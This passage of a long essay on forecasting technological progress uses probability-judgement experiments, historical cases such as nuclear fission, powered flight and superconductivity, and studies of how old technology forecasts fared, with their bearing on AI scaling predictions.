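A general category usually has less support than its parts have when somebody names them one by one.

As a worked example, let the percentages from the full list in the car experiment be units of support. The battery, fuel system and engine have a total of 53.3 units, and the other four categories have 46.8. On the first short list, "all other problems" covered the same failures as those four categories, but students gave it only 14%. If s is its support, then s / (s + 53.3) = 0.14, so s is about 8.7. Replacing the four descriptions with one vague phrase removed more than four-fifths of their support.

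The formula also predicts the figures for the faults that stayed on the list. The total support is now 62, so the battery should get 26.4/62, or 43%, the fuel system 31% and the engine 12%. The students gave the same figures, to the nearest percentage point. The fit is looser for the second short list. The formula gives 39% for the starting system, 29% for the ignition and 10% for mischief, while the actual answers were 36%, 34% and 7%.

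According to *Support Theory*, the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but when they judge three or more possibilities separately, the total is higher. The excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies. The car question asked for a frequency, so a question about a single future event, such as whether a machine will pass an exam by 2030, may well produce a larger error.

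How a forecaster splits up a question can therefore move the answer in either direction. Listing the ways a benchmark score might rise, as Steinhardt did for MATH, gives several separate reasons to expect progress. Listing the things that all have to go right multiplies several doubts together. Both methods are legitimate, but a forecaster will tend to forecast too low by listing only obstacles and too high by listing only routes to success.

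### Too many scenarios

People who try to correct for omitted possibilities by imagining more of them can end up judging those possibilities too likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored political experts' forecasts for about two decades, describes having specialists work through branching scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 1. The experts who drew on many different ideas, and who usually forecast best, were the most affected. They were good at seeing how each scenario might come true, so they gave all of them too much probability.

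Public debate can have the same effect. In the 1970s, biologists drew attention to the remote danger that newly created organisms might escape from laboratories working on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources). Slovic and colleagues say the biologists soon regretted it, because people discussed ever more frightening scenarios and forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Talking about an unlikely event makes it easier to imagine, so people judge it more probable, whatever the evidence.

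Checking that the probabilities add up to 100% doesn't stop a forecast from depending on how the possibilities are listed. Suppose a forecaster gives scaled neural networks a 60% chance of being the first route to some goal and gives four other routes 10% each, for a total of 100%. If the forecaster then adds four more routes at 10% each, the total is 140%. Dividing everything by 1.4 brings the total back to 100%, but scaling has fallen from 60% to 43% only because the list got longer. Splitting scaling into eight varieties and leaving the alternatives as "something else" would have moved the forecast the other way. The experiments show that a list's length and detail affect the answer, but they don't establish how long a list of research routes should be.

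### Why scaling looks obvious now

Once people know how something turned out, they find it hard to recover how uncertain it was. Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told different groups different endings, and gave a comparison group only the account. Participants then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. People who thought they knew the ending gave it a higher probability than the comparison group did. They also thought the facts pointing towards it were more relevant, and were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them.

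Readers of AI's history also know how it turned out, so Moravec's essay on raw computing power and Hestness's error curves now look like the important documents of their time. If neural networks had stopped improving in 2018, the sceptics would look wise, and historians working from the same documents would probably cite McCarthy's reply to Moravec and the early failures of very deep networks instead.

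Hindsight makes the doubters seem more foolish than they were, and people remember their own views as closer to what happened than they really were. But the surprise was real, since the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest wrote down their low estimates before anyone knew the scores.

### From car faults to research decades ahead

The people in these experiments mostly forgot things they knew. A student who saw "ignition system" on the diagram recognised it at once and gave it 14%. Gettys and colleagues attribute both the short lists and people's confidence in them to memory, and their computer helped because people can recognise an idea they failed to recall. Stanford's argument about the history of science, however, is about alternatives that nobody had conceived of. The transformer was such an alternative in 1990, so nobody could have recalled it, and no list of examples could have reminded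 them of it.

In one way this makes the results more worrying. If people leave out most of the possibilities when the subject is familiar and they already know the answers, they are unlikely to do better when some of the answers don't exist yet. They will also take longer to discover what they missed than a mechanic, who finds out about an overlooked fault the same day.

In other ways the experiments exaggerate the problem. The participants worked alone or in small groups for a short time, while a research field has thousands of people and decades to think. In the task with students' courses, the benefit of combining separate lists usually levelled off at 15 to 20 people. A whole field should therefore be able to collect nearly everything that any of its members can recall, if someone asks them all and keeps the answers. This fits what happened with scaling, whose ingredients were all on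 Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire in 2012.

Experts with plenty of time still miss things. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the designers provided several separate safety systems but didn't keep their electrical cables apart, so a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Farmers were using the insecticide DDT widely before scientists had considered the side effects that later made it notorious. Such cases can't show how often expert lists fail, but they show that professional training and months of work don't guarantee a complete list.

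The experiments are most useful to forecasters as a warning against overconfidence. They provide good evidence that a list feels more complete than it is, and that people give "all other problems" too small a share when nobody spells out what it might contain. The students' estimate for "all other problems" should have been about three times as large, but that ratio depended on which faults the experimenters had removed. Nobody knows which research routes are missing from a forecaster's list, so the same ratio can't be applied there.

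## Technological surprises in other fields

Unlike an experiment on car faults, the history of technology includes real experts who judged inventions before anyone knew the outcome. The best-known collection of such judgements is in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. He divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, people have all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, people reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for decisive facts that are still undiscovered.

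Failures of nerve include underestimating a route as well as rejecting it. Clarke mentions the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. The right figure was about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket used most of its fuel working against gravity. Ignoring the weight of the tanks, a rocket's starting weight divided by its final weight is e^(v/u), where v is the total change of speed it needs and u is the speed of its exhaust. One ton per pound corresponds to a v/u of 7.6, and a million tons per pound to 21.4, so overestimating v by a factor of less than three makes the estimated weight a million times too high.

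Clarke's failures of imagination differ slightly from missed unconceived alternatives. The evidence of the time would have supported an unconceived alternative, but in Clarke's cases the evidence did not exist yet, and the experts' mistake was to leave no room for its discovery. The two can be hard to tell apart, as in his main example, the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that nobody could ever know what the stars were made of. Clarke thinks no one at the time could have imagined the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements by their light. But some twenty years before Comte wrote, Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, which turned out to be caused by chemical elements.

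### Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1942

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton at Cambridge split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each reaction released about 17 million electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy), far more than one proton carried. But at 500,000 volts only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction, so each reaction took about 50 trillion electronvolts. The experiment used roughly three million times as much energy as it released.

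On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from nuclear reactions was "talking moonshine". *The Times* used that wording, according to Today in Science History, while *Nature* printed "the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported him as saying that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine, which sounds more final.

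Retellings often omit Rutherford's qualification. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he stressed he was speaking of the means and knowledge then available, and that Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed with him. The qualification only partly excuses him, because a 1939 biography also quotes him as saying that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale.

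Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled thinking of a way round the problem while crossing a London street. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more. After 81 rounds, a single neutron would have split 2.4 × 10^24 nuclei, or nearly a kilogram of uranium-235. But if each reaction caused only 0.9 more on average, the chain would typically die out after about ten reactions. The chain could keep growing only if that average was above one, and Rutherford's proton beams gave no information about it.

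Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 that explained how much material a chain reaction would need and mentioned uranium and thorium among the unstable elements. This was specific enough to act on. He wanted to test all 92 elements and thought £2,000 would pay for it. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed, and the physicists Szilard approached were unenthusiastic. His own favourite, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. After experiments on indium also failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent.

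The next day, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted the results that revealed fission, in which a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and breaks into two large pieces. The chemist Ida Noddack had already suggested in 1934 that bombarded uranium might be breaking into large fragments, but she did not test the idea and physicists ignored her. Someone else described how to multiply such a reaction that same year, but nobody combined the two ideas.

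When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he saw at once that it should release neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, had thought of this too, but his first response to Szilard's concern about a chain reaction was "Nuts!" He explained that the possibility was remote, about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons.

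People now cite this exchange in the debate about the dangers of AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents it as Fermi's response to Szilard's 1933 idea and leaves out the discovery of fission. That makes Fermi look more stubborn than he was. Fission had been discovered only weeks earlier, and no one had yet measured how many neutrons it released. The 10% figure also comes from Szilard's memory some two decades later.

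The same page rightly criticises one argument in Fermi's defence, that chain reactions must be impossible because the Earth had not already exploded. Engineers can arrange atoms in ways that don't occur naturally. Chain reactions have also occurred naturally at least once. In 1972, scientists found that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained them about two billion years ago. Still, one event that Fermi gave a 10% chance doesn't show that he was badly calibrated, and he set up an experiment to test whether a chain reaction was possible.

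Szilard, Fermi and Herbert Anderson were inclined to think that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until George Placzek pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons. Szilard turned to graphite instead. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) describes how the two men worked together on the question despite their differences. Fermi's team started the first reactor, built of uranium and graphite, in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

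Clarke treats Rutherford as a case of failed imagination, which is fair if Rutherford really meant "ever". Szilard, by contrast, had imagined an alternative, and other physicists rejected it for nearly five years. They had good reason to doubt it, since he could not name an element that worked, but that was a poor reason not to spend £2,000 looking for one. Even that search could have failed, because Fermi's group had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and mistaken the result for new, heavier elements.

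### Powered flight, 1901 to 1908

Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the most famous scientists in the United States, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901) that a machine able to carry even one man through the air would require "some new metal or some new force". Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and Newcomb expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful one and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

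The geometry is right, but a larger machine can also fly faster. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can stay up by flying 1.41 times as fast. If the design is otherwise the same, it needs 11.3 times the power from an engine eight times as heavy. The engine must therefore produce 41% more power for its weight, which is a problem for engine builders and doesn't require a new force of nature.

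Newcomb's most quoted statement comes from a later essay, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906). He wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine in which men would fly long distances, and that he considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. Clarke quotes the sentence almost exactly, but also says that after the Wright brothers' success, Newcomb retreated to claiming that an aeroplane could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot. Newcomb had already written in 1901 that a flying machine could not be expected to carry more than its owner, so Clarke's account may misdate that remark to a time when it would have been more embarrassing.

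Newcomb's essays left out much of what engineers knew. The later one considered only steam and electric power, although Alberto Santos-Dumont had won a prize in 1901 for flying a petrol-powered airship round a course in Paris. The engineer Octave Chanute recounts the flight in a passage quoted by Today in Science History. Newcomb also asked how a pilot could ever stop without falling to the ground. Neither essay mentions gliding, although glider pilots had been landing safely for years. Otto Lilienthal made some 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s, and *Chanute Experiments* describes how Chanute's trials progressed from paper models to larger ones carrying bricks and then to full-sized machines.

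In the same month as the *McClure's* article, Wilbur Wright gave a lecture to engineers in Chicago. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wright (1901) divided the problem into wings, engines, and balance and steering, and considered the first two partly solved. The remaining problem was control, which someone could practise on a glider. Yet he admitted in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, though in another version of the story he said a thousand.

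The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903, for at most 59 seconds. By October 1905 they could stay up for half an hour, but according to American Heritage they then stopped flying until 1908. Many people did not believe them. In January 1906 Scientific American, the leading American popular science magazine, published *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances*. The editor then sent eleven questions to 17 people the Wrights had named as witnesses. In April, the magazine's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) dropped the word "fabled" and reported the brothers' statement that they had made 160 flights, averaging a mile each. Newcomb dated the preface of his book two months later and kept the chapter on flight.

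The Wrights were partly to blame for the doubt. They were trying to protect their patent, and when a magazine published *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908), its editor noted that their earlier statements had given results without explaining the method. *Scientific American* accepted in May 1908 that there could be "no further doubt", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and Wilbur's public flights in France that summer convinced nearly everyone else. Doubt had lasted more than four years after the first flight, although a few letters to witnesses could have removed most of it in 1904.

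Clarke calls Newcomb's error a failure of nerve, and flight was clearly an alternative Newcomb had considered and rejected. He didn't lack imagination. He believed that people almost never solve an old problem except by discovering something their predecessors had no conception of, and he speculated about metals a hundred times as strong as steel and about reversing gravity. In effect, he gave nearly all his probability to the catch-all for unknown discoveries and too little to the gliders and engines that already existed. This is the opposite of the mistake Stanford's argument warns experts against, which is trusting their lists of alternatives too much.

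### High-temperature superconductivity, 1986 to 1987

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. In 1973 the record stood at 23 kelvin, or 250 degrees below zero Celsius, and nobody beat it for 13 years. The accepted theory, published in 1957 by John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, explained why progress was so hard. Vibrating atoms in a metal can bind its electrons into pairs, and for weak binding the temperature limit is roughly

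T = 1.13 θ e^(−1/g)

where θ measures how fast the atoms vibrate, expressed as a temperature, and g measures how strongly the vibrations bind the electrons. With θ at 300 kelvin, a g of 0.3 gives 12 kelvin and a g of 0.4 gives 28.

The ceiling came from an additional judgement that very strong binding would make the crystal unstable, not from the formula itself. In 1968 William McMillan estimated that the best known family of metals might superconduct at up to about 40 kelvin, and many physicists came to see about 30 as the practical limit. They mostly tested metals and alloys. They knew that some oxides could superconduct, one of them at 13 kelvin, but few thought these ceramic-like materials worth a systematic search.

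Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller began searching for superconductivity in metal oxides at IBM's laboratory near Zurich in 1983. In January 1986 they cooled an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper and saw its resistance start to drop sharply at around 35 kelvin. They submitted their paper in April and began its title with "Possible" because physicists had heard many false claims. French chemists in Caen had already made closely related compounds but had not cooled them far enough to notice the drop.

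Other laboratories confirmed the result by the end of the year. Early in 1987 the groups of Maw-Kuen Wu and Paul Chu replaced lanthanum with yttrium and found superconductivity at 93 kelvin, above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant. In March, physicists crowded into a New York hotel for a session on the new materials that lasted past three in the morning. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that autumn.

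Oxides as a group were a neglected alternative, but hardly anyone had even thought of looking at copper oxides. Resistance to the idea collapsed within months because it was easy to test. A laboratory could mix and bake the powders in a few days and cool the result with equipment it already owned. In 1990, believers in large neural networks had no such quick way to convince their colleagues.

The same physicists and their governments then made the opposite mistake. They correctly judged that a scientific barrier was gone, but underestimated the engineering that remained. In July 1987 President Reagan opened a federal conference on the commercial uses of superconductors, and newspapers promised levitating trains and power lines without losses. But the new materials are brittle and conduct current poorly between their grains, so manufacturers took well over a decade to produce long lengths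 of useful wire. Most hospital scanners still use a niobium alloy cooled with liquid helium.

The old theory also turned out not to forbid much. In 2001 Japanese researchers found that magnesium diboride, a simple compound that chemists had known since the 1950s, superconducts at 39 kelvin by the ordinary mechanism. Since 2015, hydrogen-rich compounds under very high pressure have been found to superconduct above 200 kelvin by the same mechanism. The theory was sound, and the low temperature ceiling came from experience with the materials people had happened to try.

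### Fusion power and the Fifth Generation computer

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. The hydrogen bomb had shown by 1952 that fusion worked, and the fuel is plentiful. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that a method of controlling fusion would be found within two decades.

In January 1958 Cockcroft, by then the director of Britain's atomic research laboratory, told reporters he was 90% certain that neutrons from a machine called ZETA came from fusion caused by heat. The claim was false, and the laboratory had withdrawn it by May. People repeat this story much less often than the one about Fermi, who gave a 10% chance to something that was true.

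From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the usual measure of fusion performance, which combines the fuel's density, temperature and how long it holds its heat, doubled roughly every two years. In 1997 a European machine produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected a machine to break even within a few years, but the next step required a far larger reactor, ITER, which governments agreed to build only in 2006 and which is still under construction. In December 2022 an American laser experiment released more energy than the laser light delivered, 3.15 megajoules from 2.05, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

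Clarke held that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. Fusion is at least an awkward case for that rule after seventy years, though its supporters can say that nobody wanted it enough to pay for it. American planners wrote in 1976 that a low, steady budget would never produce a working reactor, and later budgets fell below that level. A forecaster who extends a trend is also predicting that somebody will pay for the next step. Companies did pay for it with language models, partly because each model could earn money before the next one was ready, whereas an experimental fusion reactor earns nothing.

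Japan's Fifth Generation project was a bet on a route to AI. The trade ministry presented the plan in Tokyo in October 1981 and started work in 1982. Over ten years it spent about 54 billion yen, some $400 million at the time, on computers that would reason quickly by logic, draw on large stores of written knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The plan looked sensible because programs built from experts' rules were starting to save companies money, and Japan had just overtaken American firms in memory chips. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a widely read book that the United States might lose the lead in computing. The American and British governments launched large programmes of their own.

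The engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors and a programming language to run on them. But by the time the project ended in 1992, ordinary workstations had become so fast that few customers needed special logic machines, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The bigger disappointment was that faster logic did not produce the conversation and understanding the planners had promised. People still had to write down the knowledge, and the resulting systems failed easily in situations their rules did not cover.

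The project is an important exception to Moravec's claim that with enough power anything will fly. It supplied the computing power, but its approach could not make much use of it. The ministry's next programme, Real World Computing, did include neural networks. It ran for about a decade from 1992 and produced no breakthrough either, because the data and computing power those networks needed were still years away.

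In both fusion and the Fifth Generation, experts accepted a known route and were too optimistic about how soon it would succeed. Those who doubted the dates were right, though they are now largely forgotten. Neither case is an example of any of the three failures.

### What famous cases leave out

Newcomb's 1901 article also describes a doubt that proved correct. Some years earlier, Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to test whether explosions in the sky would make it rain. Scientists who called the attempt absurd were ridiculed, while more cautious people thought it was worth trying. The scientists were right, but books about the future rarely quote them. In the summer of 2023, most specialists doubted a Korean claim that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Other laboratories proved them right within weeks, and people are already forgetting the episode.

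Selective memory can greatly distort the historical record. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas and 20 of them eventually work. If writers remember 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the 980 that failed, experts will have been wrong in 75% of the remembered cases but only 2% of all cases. Clarke's best-known law is that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong", and it rests on examples chosen in this way. The same problem affects any list of people who foresaw neural networks.

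Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, criticise a broader habit of predicting the future of AI from historical patterns. They argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree much more about how history works than about the technology. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that the rate of progress would approach infinity by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made the same kind of error in the other direction. Theodore Modis, who believes that growth normally follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, fitted such a curve to early figures for internet use and expected use to stop growing at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%.

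It is even easier to choose an analogy to suit a conclusion than to choose a curve. Someone who expects AI to surprise the doubters will mention the Wright brothers, and someone who doesn't will mention fusion. But Fisher and Severini go too far when they conclude that the debate depends on questions that may never be fully answerable. People can measure whether error falls with scale and by how much, and they have scored many forecasts of AI progress. The criticism applies best to broad claims about the direction of history.

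In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) defend a more limited use of the atomic case. They imagine that countries had developed the bomb in the early 1930s, during the Depression and the rise of Hitler, to show how much a technology's effects depend on when it arrives. They concede that there can be no direct evidence about events that never happened. Forecasters can use this kind of exercise to identify possibilities, but not to estimate how probable they are.

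Rejecting an analogy doesn't settle anything either. In a 1936 review in *Nature*, the astronomer Richard Woolley dismissed a book on space travel. Its author had asked readers to remember that experts once thought flight impossible, and Woolley answered that such an analogy "may be misleading". He was right as a matter of logic, just as Newcomb was right that past wonders don't prove that everything is possible. But the American engineer Robert Goddard had published his calculations on rockets in 1919 and launched one with liquid fuel in 1926. Readers could have checked Goddard's figures to find out whether rockets could leave the Earth, without considering aeroplanes.

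## How well technology forecasts have done in general

Famous cases are a biased sample, so several researchers have scored whole sets of old forecasts. The share that came true ranges from 14% to 76%, but much of that difference comes from how the researchers defined success.

### Four sets of forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and they judged about 45% to have come true. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and business computers did best, while those of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

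Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, rejects the milder reading that they only thought most of the innovations had a good chance. He points out that they followed the hundred with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they put at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range goes up to five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought each of the first hundred was more likely than that. If so, they expected more than 83 of the hundred to come true, and about 45 did.

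Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from reports, a magazine article and a novel, all published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged whether each technology had been built and tested, gone on sale or entered experimental use in any country. The average score was 76%. The test was generous because a technology that arrived twenty years early still counted. Kott and Perconti had also dropped vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats.

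Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, were much stricter about dates. They counted a forecast as a success only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, early or late. By this rule, according to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. If someone in 2000 had predicted a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success. Fye's team would count it as a failure because the technology didn't arrive between 2014 and 2026.

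For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky wanted to study people whose fame did not come from accurate predictions. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions in the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and rated a prediction as difficult if it seemed to go well beyond the conventional wisdom of its time. The table covers predictions looking at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous results.

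| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

Most of these predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average timeframe of the same writer's dated predictions. Many were also vague. For example, Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because it took him to mean mass travel, but another reader might have marked it right because of Sputnik.

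Karnofsky concludes that people often get 40 to 50% of interesting long-range predictions right, and that their worse fault is overconfidence. That seems fair, but a hit rate alone is weak evidence of skill because it can include easy predictions, such as Heinlein's correct prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

### What hit rates leave out

Forecasts about computing did best in three of the four studies. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for forecasts about technologies that gather or process information, and 65% for those with mainly physical effects. In Fye's sample, forecasts about computers and robots were the most accurate.

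Computing's advantage is odd, given how badly people forecast AI. The scoring explains part of it. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 comes true even if the thing arrives much earlier, so a field that everyone underestimates can score very well. The economist John Kay points out that someone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress in materials, transport and medicine would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. Fye's team did penalise events that came too soon, so some of computing's advantage is probably real.

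Lists of predictions also leave out the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a more profound limitation than any problem with the judging, and say failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as predicting one that never comes. To measure such failures, a study would have to list the important technologies of 2020 and look for each in the forecasts of the 1990s. None of the four studies did this, so their hit rates don't measure how often experts left out the approach that eventually succeeded.

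Past forecasts don't support a general rule about timing. Fye's team found that they were as likely to be too early as too late. An individual's errors can be more consistent. About half of the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 were at least roughly true, but among his predictions for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

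A forecaster can extend a measured trend instead of asking for opinions. In a 2012 study for the US Defense Department by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinions did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. In its general form, the cost y of one unit of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

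y = B e^(−kt)

Here t is time, B is the starting cost and k is the rate of decline. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft, relates cost to x, the total number of units ever made:

y = B x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 21% if the exponent w is one-third. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. A buyer who wants a lower price can wait if Moore's law holds, but under Wright's law the price falls only if somebody keeps buying.

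Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted every formula to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted badly, a sign of overfitting.

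Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production is x = A e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a rate of decline k = wg. With g = 0.3 and w = 1/3, k is 0.1 and the cost falls by about 10% a year. Using both laws gives a forecaster little extra safety because their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows.

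In AI, a scaling law relates loss to compute much as Wright's law relates cost to production, while a graph of benchmark scores against dates is closer to Moore's law.

### Experts against curves

Solar power is the best-known case in which extrapolating a trend gave better forecasts than experts did. A solar module that could generate one watt in full sunlight cost $256 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013. After adjusting for inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the average decline since 1980 at about 10% a year.

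In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues tested forecasts from four simple models and from expert elicitations, which are structured interviews or questionnaires in which specialists give probabilities, against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The researchers report in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the true cost, and that the models' middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six.

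The researchers warn against concluding that models always forecast better than experts. The comparison covered at most ten years and a few related technologies, so one unexpected boom in clean energy could have affected most of the results. Experts can also know when a recent change in prices won't last. Solar prices rose for several years before 2009, and Nagy's team noted that people in the industry correctly expected the rise to be brief.

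The cost of wind power fell faster than specialists expected, and faster than extending the past trend would have predicted. Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, surveyed wind specialists in 2015, and within about five years costs had fallen below even the low estimates to which they had given a 10% chance. Each doubling of onshore wind capacity was cutting costs by 35 to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate.

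Specialists may hesitate to forecast a steep trend even when they can see it. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast that costs will fall 80% in ten years, although solar costs had already fallen that much. Energy experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

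Experts may forecast costs better if they judge what a technology is like today instead of guessing its future price. Simple, mass-produced technologies tend to get cheaper faster. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for similar technologies. When they checked the method against solar and wind, 83 to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

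### How wide the range should be

Farmer and Lafond worked out how far to trust a trend line for cost by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effect of the shock lasts. They forecast cost by taking the average yearly change over the past m years and continuing it for t more years.

Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly changes. The future shocks add up to a variance of s²t. The average change is also only an estimate, with a variance of s²/m, and using it for t years multiplies the error by t. This adds s²t²/m, so

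variance of log cost ≈ s²(t + t²/m)

For solar modules, s is about 0.15. With 20 years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × 15, or about 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or a factor of about three, each way. If a module costs $1 and the price has been falling by about 10% a year, the middle forecast is 37 cents and the range runs from 12 cents to $1.15. With only five years of data, the factor would be at least five.

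Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years from past data. The squared errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but were about twice the predicted size. A year of unusually fast or slow change tends to be followed by another like it, so shocks cancel out less than the formula assumes. Their correction widens the range in the solar example to a factor of about 4.6 either way, from 8 cents to $1.69.

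Even this may be too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, that had not clearly improved over the whole period. A forecaster at the start could not have known which ones to leave out. The method also needs a unit that keeps its meaning. A watt means the same thing now as it did in 1980, but AI researchers keep replacing their benchmarks as models master them.

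The formula has held up so far for solar. Starting from the 2013 price, its middle forecast for 2024 was about 27 cents a watt. In late 2024, Chinese factories were selling modules wholesale for about 10 cents a watt, far below the middle forecast but inside the corrected 95% range.

### How often progress jumps

A trend can also break suddenly. In a 2020 study, AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for single advances that equaled many years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten that clearly equaled more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the yttrium superconductor of 1987. At least 27 of the trends therefore had no jump that large. Such jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole, because the team looked mainly where people already suspected them.

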